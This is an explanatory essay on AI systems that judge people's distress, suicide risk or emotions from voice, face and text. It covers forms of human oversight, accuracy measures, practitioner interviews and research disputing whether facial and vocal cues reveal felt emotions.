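# Human oversight of AI that reads people: nonverbal cues, their limits, and where a person must decide

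## The judgments, the signals and the people involved

AI systems that read people use what someone writes, says or does on camera to make a judgment about them, such as that a caller is suicidal or a job applicant is insincere. The intended users include therapists, crisis lines, mediators, employers and police forces. The systems analyze words, nonverbal cues (anything a person conveys apart from words, such as facial movement, gaze, posture, tone, pace and pauses), or both. Their mistakes can do serious harm, and the usual safeguard is human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

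An invented call to a crisis line shows what there is to oversee. After talking for some minutes about losing her room, the caller tells the counsellor, "I'm fine." He has to decide whether to take her at her word, ask again or send someone to her door. Meanwhile, software processing the same audio has put "high risk" on his screen. Counsellors do face such decisions, and researchers have built classifiers of this kind. In *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that a phone counsellor cannot see the caller and can rely only on words, silences and voice quality.

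Neither a caller's words nor the software's label is enough to judge suicide risk. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who later died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. Some may have hidden such thoughts and others may not yet have had any, since follow-up in the cohort studies averaged nine years. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* cites several studies in which most of the patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal ideas at their final interview. The best classifier that Su and colleagues trained missed 24% of the high-risk clips in the test. The test also included nothing like "I'm fine", because every clip came from a passage in which the caller was talking about suicide.

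The call is a high-stakes interpersonal setting, meaning the outcome matters greatly to someone and depends on reading another person. Custody mediations and police interviews are also such settings. Screening a mammogram is not, because although the stakes are high, it doesn't involve judging the patient's sincerity. People misread each other in these settings even when no software is involved. In the Los Angeles Times' *Autistic people are more likely to experience suicidal crisis* (2026), Rae Waters Haight, who is autistic, recalls contacting a text crisis line some years ago. The counsellor asked whether there was anything in his house that he could use to hurt himself. Haight took the question literally, mentally went through the rooms and answered yes, though he had no intention of using any of it, and the counsellor sent the police.

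### From signal to decision

Getting from the caller's voice to a decision takes four steps, and each rests on the one before.

| Stage | On the call | What this stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded signal | Low-quality phone audio of two words and a pause | Nothing about the person yet; the phone line has already dropped part of the sound |
| Displayed expression | A low, trembling voice says "I'm fine" | A description that another observer could check against the recording |
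| Felt state | The caller is in despair | A claim about what she is experiencing, for which the usual evidence is her own account |
| Intention or character | She means to kill herself tonight | A claim about what she will do, or what sort of person she is |
| Decision | Keep her talking, or send an ambulance | A view of which mistake would be worse, and the authority to act on it |

Under EU law, detecting an expression counts as emotion recognition only when it is used to infer what the person feels. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, an unofficial copy of part of the EU's AI Act, excludes detecting a frown, a smile or a raised voice unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. In an example from Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, identifying a smile becomes emotion recognition when the system concludes that the person is happy. Psychologists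 dispute how far a face supports that conclusion.

Haight's counsellor made a mistake later in the chain, getting the words right but inferring an intention they did not contain. A correct reading at one stage therefore does not prevent a wrong inference at the next. The Los Angeles Times also reports that counsellors hung up on autistic callers because they took a silence to mean that the callers had walked away. Those counsellors made their mistake at the first step, when they decided what the silence showed.

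Many systems return only a final judgment. A "high risk" label, for example, is a claim about what the caller may do, based on the audio. It doesn't include a description of her voice that the counsellor could compare with what he hears.

### How software turns a recording into a score

Most such software converts a recording into a form that a statistical model can use. The model is trained on labeled examples and produces an output.

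The older way to represent a voice is to measure its acoustic properties. Su and colleagues took calls from a hotline in northwest China, removed the counsellor's voice and computed quantities such as pitch, jitter (how much the pitch varies from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next) and shimmer (the same for loudness). With 50 basic measurements, their best model was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. They then computed 6,373 statistics for each clip, kept the 50 that were most informative about the label, and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. That model classified 75% of the test clips correctly.

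For written messages, the equivalent is a word list. According to Dnews' *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «βλέπει» τον κίνδυνο αυτοκτονίας μέσα στις λέξεις*, a Greek news report, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled about 60 words or phrases for each of 49 risk factors and used them to estimate risk in about 16,000 conversations from the text-message service Crisis Text Line. A professional can see which phrases raised the score, which is more than most systems offer, but the same phrase can mean different things in different contexts.

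Newer systems rely on a large language model (LLM), a general model trained on very large amounts of text. They often include components that accept sound and images. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 176 publications on such systems. The most common design converts audio and video into text, which loses much of what the voice and face conveyed, and the language model then reasons over that text.

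*Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to restore some of the vocal cues that a transcript loses. The researchers used 154 calls to a Chinese hotline, about 100 hours in all, which two experts had sorted into no crisis, low crisis, and medium-to-high crisis. One program transcribed each call. A second, which accepts speech, wrote short notes on how the caller sounded, and the researchers inserted those notes at the matching places in the transcript. A text model they had trained on the hotline's calls then assigned a probability to each of the three levels. In their example, a caller mentions being forced to move out of a school dormitory. The remark could pass for neutral in writing, but the note beside it records a trembling voice and obvious sobbing.

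The full system classified 80.5% of calls correctly, against 76.4% without the notes. That gap is only suggestive, because there were few calls and accuracy varied considerably between test subsets. Accuracy was much lower for the alternatives, at 56.4% for a model that took in the audio directly and 48.6% for hand-made acoustic measurements.

The note also contains the words "extreme sadness and helplessness". It therefore mixes a displayed expression, which anyone with the recording could check, with a felt state, which nobody can hear. The text model receives both as fact. The software has already made the inference from expression to feeling, the step that matters most in law, before the final model produces anything.

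What the score means depends on the training labels. Su and colleagues used the judgments of raters with a background in clinical psychology, who listened to the calls and assessed the callers' suicidal thoughts and plans. In Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, the labels came from the answers that operators of a Lebanese helpline recorded to a standard set of questions, and the software used only transcripts. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Cognitive Distortions-Aided Suicide Risk Prediction for Long-Form Speech*, used an outcome that psychiatrists confirmed twelve months after the call. One helpline study in the systematic review *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025) used an 11-point distress scale. Joo (2025), in *Modeling Social Dynamics in Human Interaction*,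 describes a model of rapport in support groups that was trained on the 96 participants' own ratings of their sense of connection with each other member.

"High risk" on the counsellor's screen may predict either what trained listeners would conclude from the call or what will have happened to the caller a year later, depending on which of these systems is in use.

Observer labels are particularly weak when a caller at risk says "I'm fine". If she hides her intentions well enough to convince the raters, they mark her as low risk, and the model learns to associate her voice with safety. Su and colleagues left out recordings in which the caller's expression was too unclear to assess, and 164 of 525 calls remained after all exclusions. This is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but it means the reported accuracy describes the easier calls, where a counsellor needs the least help.

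The output may be a category, a probability, or a yes or no. In the study by Ma and colleagues, when the program could not interpret a model's answer, it counted the answer as a no, meaning no risk. In a live service, it would be safer for the system to refer the case to a person instead of deciding it. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases, since a system with no explicit mechanism for doing so may carry on as usual.

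### Who acts on the score

A human is in the loop when a person must judge the case before any consequential output takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts and a person monitors it and can intervene. Under full automation, nobody can stop an individual output from taking effect.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. They distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if nothing follows, and on the loop at most if the output takes effect anyway. A supervisor who must approve every ambulance is in the loop, while one who has sixty seconds to cancel an ambulance that the software has already ordered is on it. The two jobs may look much alike on a quiet night, but when the supervisor is busy with another call, an ambulance that needs approval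 waits, while one the software has already ordered goes anyway.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets the system's objectives and reviews its aggregate performance. These reviews can improve how the system treats later callers, but they come too late to help the current caller, for whom the system is in effect fully automated.

The answer also depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. A crisis line can be divided in the same way. The counsellor may decide everything that happens on the call, while software has already used callers' voices or messages to decide who waits and for how long. If the service describes itself as having a human in the loop, that may be true only of the call itself.

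A person's position in the process also does not guarantee that they judge the case. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, a mandatory signature counts as a gate even if it has become routine. The EDPS looks at what the signatory does, and considers a decision in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 deployed a tool for estimating a suspect's risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they often followed the tool.

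### Measures of accuracy

A counsellor learns little from hearing that a model is right 75% of the time, because that figure combines two different kinds of mistake. A model can also inflate its overall accuracy by guessing whichever answer is more common, so Ma and colleagues did not use it to choose between their models. Five other measures are more informative.

- Sensitivity is the share of people who have the condition whom the system flags.
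- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag.
- The base rate is how common the condition is among the people assessed.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.
- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of all the calls a system scores at 20%, about one in five should turn out to be high risk.

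In a meta-analysis, McHugh and colleagues treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide. Its sensitivity was 41% and its specificity 86%, but its positive predictive value in the cohort studies was 1.7%, so nearly all the people such a test flags will not die by suicide. The predictive value was 3.9% among psychiatric patients and 0.3% in other groups, where suicide is rarer.

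Ma and colleagues regard a missed case on a crisis line as more consequential than a false alarm, so sensitivity gets special attention there. Their best English-language model found 88.9% of the high-risk calls in the test, which works out at 16 of 18, so one more missed call would have lowered the figure by more than five points. High-risk calls made up 30% of that test set. On a line where such calls are less common, the model would have a lower positive predictive value even with the same sensitivity and specificity, so a larger share of the warnings on the counsellor's screen would be false.

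## Why practitioners keep a person in charge

Frequent false warnings give a counsellor good reason to keep the decision, but better software could remove that reason. In interviews, people who read others for a living gave researchers several other reasons. Most wanted some help from AI, but few wanted it to make the judgment for them. Their opinions are weak evidence about who judges better, because practitioners have an interest in staying necessary and none of the studies compared clients' outcomes when a person decided with their outcomes when software did. The interviews are more useful for understanding the work itself.

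### How practitioners use what they notice

A mediator helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Much of their skill is getting people to say more. Seventeen described using open-ended questions, and thirteen described speaking to each side alone, where a party can talk without having to save face. In one mediator's example, a party who complains about the room temperature may really be upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia. Software might detect anger in that person's voice, but it could not learn about the uncle's death from the voice.

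Humanitarian negotiators bargain with armed groups and governments for access to people who need aid. For *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024), Ma, Mei and colleagues interviewed 14 of these negotiators, then recruited 18 others to prepare negotiations from anonymized real cases. Each participant spent about twenty minutes with ChatGPT, then about twenty with a tool the researchers had built. One negotiator recalled drinking tea with a counterpart for weeks before the counterpart trusted him enough to discuss anything of substance. Participants complained that AI tools lose "the soft stuff", such as body language and tone of voice. They had given the software only documents, so their complaint is little evidence of how well it can read those cues.

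These practitioners mostly want software to help with preparation and paperwork. Sixteen of the mediators were interested in an AI assistant that would support a session without taking it over, ten wanted live notes or suggested questions, and eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one mediator said could take seven hours. The negotiators preferred a set of options, each with its risks, to a recommended strategy. When ChatGPT told one negotiator what to prioritize and what to avoid, the negotiator said, "that's up to me to decide". In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), therapists took a similar position on software that reviews the exercises clients do between sessions. They wanted it to mark its insights as suggestions and leave the interpretation to them.

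*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examines a WhatsApp hotline in India where software drafts replies during live conversations when a counsellor requests them, and the counsellor edits, sends or discards each draft. The researchers interviewed 20 counsellors, observed 8 at work, surveyed 56 and analyzed seven months of messages. All but one of those surveyed found the tool helpful, but they disagreed about its use in the most dangerous conversations. Suicide and self-injury were the cases where it helped most according to 11 counsellors, and least according to 8. The study did not measure client outcomes, and some of the researchers own equity in health companies.

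That puts the counsellor in the loop, but Pham and colleagues report that counsellors made no substantial edits to 70.5% of the messages. The drafts may have been good, or busy counsellors may have stopped reading them closely; the study doesn't show which. When they did edit, they most often deleted a question (55% of edited messages), and they removed expressions of empathy far more often than they added them. Observers saw some counsellors cut early questions so the client could lead the conversation.

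### A coaching tool that names no emotions

Executive coaches meet managers one to one and try to notice when a client's words and behavior don't match. Riku Arakawa and Hiromu Yakura first gave expert coaches software that sorted a client's behavior into emotion categories, as they recount in *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022). The coaches began to ignore the software once its output contradicted their own observation or intuition. They said such simple categories missed the subtle changes they were watching for.

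This doesn't show that the software was wrong, because nobody checked whether it or its users were right about the client. A second opinion is most useful when it differs from the first, but a tool can't help users correct their mistakes if they ignore it whenever its result differs from their judgment.

The replacement, which Arakawa and Yakura (2019), in *REsCUE*, describe, looks for changes in behavior and leaves their meaning to the coach. A camera tracks twelve points on the client's head and upper body, and an eye tracker follows the gaze. From these measurements the software builds a running statistical picture of how this client has been sitting and looking, in the form of two overlapping bell-shaped clusters. It then gives each new measurement *x* a score:

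score = −ln [c₁N₁(x) + c₂N₂(x)]

N₁ and N₂ are the probability densities of *x* under each cluster, and c₁ and c₂ are the clusters' weights. The less probable a posture is, given the client's earlier behavior, the higher its score. The software takes a measurement every half second and analyzes the measurements in 30-second batches to avoid reacting to every twitch. It gradually discounts older behavior, so its estimate of normal behavior changes during the session.

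When the score passes a threshold, REsCUE vibrates the coach's watch. A laptop shows typical earlier images of the client beside the unusual new ones, and buttons on the watch let the coach request more or fewer alerts. In the sequence from signal to decision, REsCUE goes only as far as the displayed expression. For example, it shows the coach that the client has leaned forward but does not infer why.

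To choose the software's inputs, Arakawa and Yakura recorded three coaches with two clients each. The coaches watched the videos and listed the ten cues in each session that best revealed the client's state of mind. The software also picked ten moments per session, and a pick counted as a match if it fell within 30 seconds of a coach's.

| What the software tracked | Share of the coaches' cues it found |
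|---|---|
| Posture and gaze | 68% |
| Posture alone | 57% |
| Gaze alone | 38% |
| Facial expression alone | 8% |
| Random choice | 11% |

The researchers suggest that coaches may think facial expressions are too obvious to list. They also suspect that the face classifier made errors, because it was suited to posed faces and could mistake the open mouth of someone talking for fear. All these figures measure agreement with the coaches, and the clients never reported what they had felt.

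Some of the software's other picks were trivial, such as someone sneezing or opening a notebook. Others seemed informative to the coaches. One coach had not noticed a client bending slightly forward. After seeing it, the coach concluded that the client had been "opening his mind" from about that moment. The coach may have missed a real cue or made up an explanation to fit the picture.

Five coaches then used the finished system in 15 sessions, and all of them praised it in interviews, but there was no comparison group. One coach had believed that a client agreed with a proposal, began to doubt it after an alert, and explained the proposal again until the client was satisfied. That was a good use of an alert, because a mistaken doubt would have wasted only a few minutes. Another coach's watch vibrated just after a probing question, and the coach "became convinced" that the question had reached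 the underlying cause of the client's problem, though the software had detected only a change in posture or gaze. REsCUE leaves the coach to interpret the client's emotions, so the coach can still get them wrong, and an alert at the right moment may make the coach more confident in a guess.

The advantage of comparing clients with their own earlier behavior, rather than with other people, is that someone who always avoids eye contact will not set off an alert by doing so. But the system needs several minutes to establish a pattern, so it will treat a client who arrives in despair and stays that way as normal. Many crisis callers would fit that description. The tool also would not work by telephone. Arakawa and Yakura left out the voice because they could not find a way to show a change in someone's speech that a coach could interpret at a glance.

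### Would the reasons survive a better system?

If software could judge distress or danger more accurately than the practitioner, some of the reasons for keeping a person in charge would no longer be convincing.

Much of the complaint about missing context would disappear if someone gave the system that context. A negotiator in Japan told Ma and colleagues that advice to seek public support for a project would fail there because the public doesn't trust nonprofits. A system could take that into account. On the Indian hotline, the software sometimes kept track of a conversation better than the counsellor did. One counsellor said that it had picked up on the absence of a client's husband, which the counsellor had missed, and that this changed the counsellor's "whole perspective". But a system would still lack information that nobody writes down. One negotiator might note only two points after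 a phone call, so software working from the file would miss most of what the negotiator had heard. Anyone who claims that a system outperforms practitioners should therefore say whether both had the same information.

The ability to ask questions is a stronger reason to keep a person in charge. Negotiators faulted ChatGPT for answering confidently when the file had gaps, though one got it to ask about them by giving it detailed instructions, so its failure to ask was partly a matter of design. Asking matters because a recording contains only what the person has already revealed. A counsellor who hears "I'm fine" can ask again, and the second answer may contain something that no analysis of the first could find. A mediator in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' study thought a session had gone quite well until the husband wrote to her that his wife was verbally abusive. "I wouldn't have noticed that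 unless he shared it with me," she said. However accurate the system is, people need a chance to correct what it has concluded about them. Software could provide that chance, but the researchers doubt that people would trust it with such a disclosure, though they did not test this.

Even if the software became more accurate, it would still make mistakes, and someone would also have to answer for them. The negotiators said that responsibility would fall to them. One said that a manager or colleague can share responsibility for the advice they give, but software can't. This doesn't mean that whoever answers for the system must also make every judgment. A crisis line could take responsibility for software that it chose, tested and monitored. If the service blames a counsellor both for following the software and for overriding it, the counsellor has responsibility but very little control.

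A stronger argument is that an accurate reading doesn't settle what to do. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined a system that interviews couples before mediation, analyzes their voices, faces and hesitations, and stops the process if the risk of domestic violence is high. Nobody has built it. In their scenario, the system is right about the violence, but stopping mediation still harms the victim, who knows that a court might award more but wants to leave the marriage as quickly as possible. Perfect detection would not determine whether safety or speed should come first. One of the negotiators made the same point, saying that they might accept more risk when more lives were at stake. This argument would hold however accurate the systems became, but it doesn't always favor the practitioner, since in the divorce case the client has the best claim to decide.

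Some of the benefit may also come from having another person listen. Arakawa's *Towards Ment'AI'ist*, an undated set of slides, summarizes 2023 interviews with eight coaches. One said that coaching works partly because clients sense that someone is investing time in them. If so, more accurate software could not replace that. Pham and colleagues cite earlier research at the hotline that offers some support. Of the clients who suspected that they were talking to an AI, 21.5% said they preferred a human. The rest expressed no such preference, so what they wanted is unknown. Clients also voiced this suspicion in 1.5% of conversations in which the counsellor had no AI assistance, so a person's presence is not always enough to make a client feel that one is there. It is also unclear how far a client is hearing from a person when the counsellor sends a draft unchanged. "They're still not my sentences,"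 one counsellor said. At most, this is a reason to keep a person in the conversation, not to have one check a risk score that the client never sees.

A legal duty to involve a person would remain until lawmakers changed it, however accurate the software became. But the duty is not evidence that the person judges better than the software.

### The case for relying more on software

Practitioners are scarce. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, cite an estimate that half of American adults who need mental health services never receive any treatment. For them, the alternative to software may be nobody. One mediator looked forward to reading transcripts of AI-led sessions and stepping in only when there was a problem, which would move her from in the loop to on the loop and let her handle more disputes. The usual alternative is to have software take over paperwork,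 which can save practitioners time without the software judging anyone. This helps where paperwork is the bottleneck, but not when a person still can't reach a counsellor tonight. Pham and colleagues suggest offering an AI counsellor, with a person available if needed, to clients who are willing to use one, and sending the others to a human. They call the feasibility of this an open question.

Practitioners are also inconsistent. One coach admitted to sometimes losing focus on days with seven or eight clients, and another realized while using REsCUE how many cues they had missed. People are little better than chance at spotting lies. Even the researchers in the hotline study, who could take their time over interview transcripts, at first agreed only modestly on which themes a passage contained. Their agreement score was 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

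Arakawa and Yakura propose using software to detect cues and leaving the interpretation to people. This helps when a coach misses a cue, but not when two coaches interpret the same cue differently. A service also cannot assume that adding a person to an accurate system will improve it. Pham and colleagues cite research in which people working with AI did worse than the AI alone, and other research in which they did better than either people or AI alone. A service that keeps a person to catch the software's mistakes should test whether that person catches more mistakes than they introduce.

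Bias is another objection. In one school dispute, a mediator brought in a junior colleague who shared a background with the Central American students. The colleague chatted with them in Spanish slang, then told them what they had done wrong. The Armenian students on the other side withdrew, and the mediation stalled. Software would have no personal ties to either side, but a model trained on practitioners' labels can reproduce their prejudices. Garcia Ayala and colleagues also warn that an abuser may seem calm and a traumatized victim incoherent or hostile, so a system that treats composure as a good sign would favor the abuser. A human mediator can make the same mistake, but a flawed system in wide use would repeat it across many cases, although the repetition would also make it easier for an auditor to find.

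Finally, some people may tell a machine what they would not tell a person. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a conversational AI during a mental health crisis. Some had no access to a professional, and others feared stigma or didn't want to burden anyone. This is good evidence that some people will approach software when they would avoid a person. It doesn't show that they disclose more to software, because the survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis and didn't compare what they told it with what they told anyone else. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who regarded contact with another person as an essential step in managing a crisis. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that the software should help users take that step. Their respondents had chosen to talk to an AI, whereas someone who calls a crisis line to reach a person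 may not know that software is scoring her voice.

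## Saying what the system must infer and what counts as a right answer

A crisis line that orders software to "detect distress" could get several quite different products, depending on how far the software goes from measuring a signal to making a decision. Any of them could show the counsellor the same word, but the word would mean something different about the caller in each product, and it would take different evidence to prove it wrong. Nobody can test the software until the service chooses which product it wants.

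| What "distress" could mean | Evidence that would settle it | What a model trained on that evidence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Her voice trembles or breaks | Trained coders mark where they hear it | A sound |
| She comes across as distressed | Several listeners rate the call | Listeners' opinions |
| She feels distressed | She rates her own distress during the call or just after it | What callers report about themselves |
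| She will hurt herself within a week | Hospital and follow-up records | Recorded harm, after whatever help she received |

As with the hotline classifiers, a model trained on listeners' labels will learn the listeners' mistakes. If listeners also labeled the test calls, the test will count those mistakes as correct answers. Outcome records have a different problem, because a caller in great danger whom the counsellor helps is recorded as someone who was safe.

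El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) note in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* that large collections of emotional speech are typically labeled only with listeners' opinions, and that self-reports are rare.

A testable target specifies the people, the measure and the time, as in "callers to this line who rate their distress at 8 or more out of 10 at the end of the call." Saying that a caller meets this target is a claim about how the caller feels, and the rating can show it to be false. A service that also needs to know what callers will do in the coming week has to write a second target and collect different labels for it.

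### Inferring an emotion from a movement

Someone who sees a scowl and concludes that the person is angry is making a reverse inference, from an effect back to its supposed cause. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, write this as a conditional probability, p(anger | scowl), meaning the probability that a person is angry given that she is scowling. Experiments that make people angry and film their faces measure the opposite, p(scowl | anger), which is how often angry people scowl. The two can be far apart. Bayes' theorem connects them:

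p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) p(anger) / [p(scowl | anger) p(anger) + p(scowl | not angry) p(not angry)]

Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial movement must meet before anyone can treat it as the expression of an emotion.

- Reliability: people who have the emotion make the movement more often than chance would predict. This corresponds to sensitivity.
- Specificity: people rarely make the movement for other reasons, such as confusion, indigestion or an attempt to influence someone.
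- Generalizability: the pattern holds up in other studies, populations and situations.
- Validity: the person really has the emotion, according to evidence other than somebody's interpretation of the face.

In research on how people label photographs of faces, reliability and specificity rates of 70 to 90% count as strong evidence, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak. These bands are lenient for decisions about individuals. Suppose scowling had a reliability and a specificity of 80%, and one in ten parties to a mediation were angry at any given moment. Only 31% of the people scowling would then be angry, so software that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong more than twice as often as right.

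Validity is the hardest criterion to meet, because Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measurement that reliably identifies an emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore rely on what participants say they feel, what observers think, or their own assumptions, such as that snakes frighten people. The accuracy they report is a rate of agreement between human judgments. A buyer who hears that a system is 90% accurate should ask whose judgment it agreed with.

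### How often the expected face appears

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of how people's faces moved during happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. A 2018 version of the analysis, which Barrett and colleagues describe, covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. The predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% across individual emotions. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of the emotion was 0.31. In the 2021 version, the correlation was 0.30, and the predicted expression appeared on average in 23% of episodes when the researchers counted partial expressions and 13% when they required the full one.

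By the cut-offs above, this is weak evidence at best. Software that detects anger only by a textbook scowl would miss most anger. It is harder to say how often a scowl would be a false alarm, because most of the studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion. That rate makes a big difference. If 22% of angry people scowl and one person in ten is angry, a scowl indicates anger 55% of the time when 2% of people who aren't angry also scowl, but only 20% of the time when 10% of them do.

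Barrett and colleagues also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, which may stir stronger feelings than film clips in a laboratory. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is reputed to be the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

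People come much closer to the textbook expressions when they pose. Developers often train emotion recognition systems on acted faces, so a system can do well on a test set of posed photographs and still fail with people who aren't posing.

Even professional actors vary in the facial expressions they use to portray the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers assigned each scenario to one of 13 emotions using ratings from 839 people who read the scenarios without seeing the photographs. Three experts recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved. Fear, happiness and surprise were the only emotions for which the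 actors produced the predicted expression with at least moderate reliability and specificity.

Le Mau and colleagues also used an algorithm to group scenarios with similar ratings across all 13 emotions, without first assigning each scenario to a single emotion. In one group, the actors consistently smiled with raised cheeks, but readers had associated the scenarios with interest, pride and surprise as well as happiness. Other participants then rated the faces, some with the scenario and some without it, and the scenario changed which emotions they saw. The researchers studied how actors portray emotions and did not ask the actors what they felt. But the results show that annotators who see only a cropped face may label it differently from annotators who know what was happening.

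### Where the researchers disagree

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, reaches the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It notes that the association is larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. The two papers disagree about how strong a link must be to count as reliable. A correlation of about 0.3 is good evidence that emotions and facial signals are connected, which matters for a theory of emotion. But it also means that differences in one account for only about 9% of the differences in the other, far too little to judge a particular person.

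The best-known evidence for universal expressions mostly links them to situations, not to what people feel. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to look for 16 types of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type tended to appear in particular contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions. Bownds (2020) quotes a passage from the article that mentions fireworks, weddings and sporting competitions. The study is strong evidence that people in different countries use their faces in similar ways. But it did not link expressions to what the people in the videos felt, and a wedding guest who smiles out of politeness fits the pattern as well as one who is overjoyed. The study is therefore compatible with the findings of Durán and Fernández-Dols.

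For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 participants in six countries to copy expressions from photographs and rate what each one conveyed. Using a neural network, they found 28 distinct dimensions in the answers. Several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion software. Their results would help someone build a system that predicts how people will interpret a face, but they don't establish that the interpretation is right.

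The evidence conflicts more directly on whether people everywhere recognize the same expressions. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, describes the classic research in Papua New Guinea, in which members of a preliterate group showed how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognized the emotions with high accuracy. But Barrett and colleagues cite later work in which Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear. Even if the earlier result is correct, it concerns faces that people made on request.

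Defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that certain emotions evolved as distinct states with their own signals, have also changed their position. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and argue that people signal emotion through gaze, voice, head movement, posture and touch as well as the face. *The expression of awe* (Keltner and Monroy, 2026) describes awe as a coordinated pattern of mouth and gaze activity, short vocal sounds and an upward tilt of the head, with "some degree of universality".

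Under this newer version of the theory, a system that classifies emotions from the face alone misses much of the signal, so a vendor can't cite the theory to support such a system. The theory does give a reason to expect that combining several signals will work better, but developers would have to test this against something other than observers' opinions. Whether faces reliably mirror emotions is still "highly contested", according to Lee, Hwang and Kim (2026) in *From seeing to showing*. They also note that researchers have studied how people perceive expressions far more than how people produce them.

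### When observers and the person disagree

There is a similar dispute about speech. El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether models trained on observer labels can predict what speakers say they feel. They used two common measures of emotion: activation, which runs from calm to excited, and valence, which runs from negative to positive. A panicking caller has high activation and negative valence, while a flat, hopeless caller has low activation and negative valence.

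To compare predictions with ratings, they used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's predictions, μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the speakers' ratings, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two. A CCC of 1 means that every prediction equals the rating, and 0 means no agreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low. Suppose every prediction is exactly 0.2 above the speaker's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.67.

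The researchers trained an audio model and two text models on podcast recordings that observers had labeled. They then tested the models on two other collections, one of natural monologues that the speakers rated immediately afterwards and one of acted conversations that the speakers rated after watching themselves on video. They also tried general-purpose language models without further training. The audio model's results show where the agreement fails.

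| CCC between | Observers and speakers | Audio model and observers | Audio model and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural monologues, activation | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Natural monologues, valence | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Acted conversations, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Acted conversations, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In the natural monologues, the model had learned to predict how excited a speaker would sound to observers (activation). But the observers' ratings were unrelated to how excited the speakers said they were, so the model's predictions were too. A more powerful model trained on the same labels would probably match the observers' ratings more closely without getting any closer to the speakers' own. Most of the other models also scored near 0 for activation and about 0.3 for valence.

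The observers may still have been right. The speakers gave one rating for about two minutes of speech, while the observers rated segments of about twelve seconds, and people may judge their own excitement poorly. Averaging the observers' ratings over the whole monologue did not improve agreement on activation, which fell to −0.18. The higher agreement in the acted conversations is less reassuring because actors make emotions easy to recognize, and speakers who watch themselves on video before answering are partly judging themselves as observers would.

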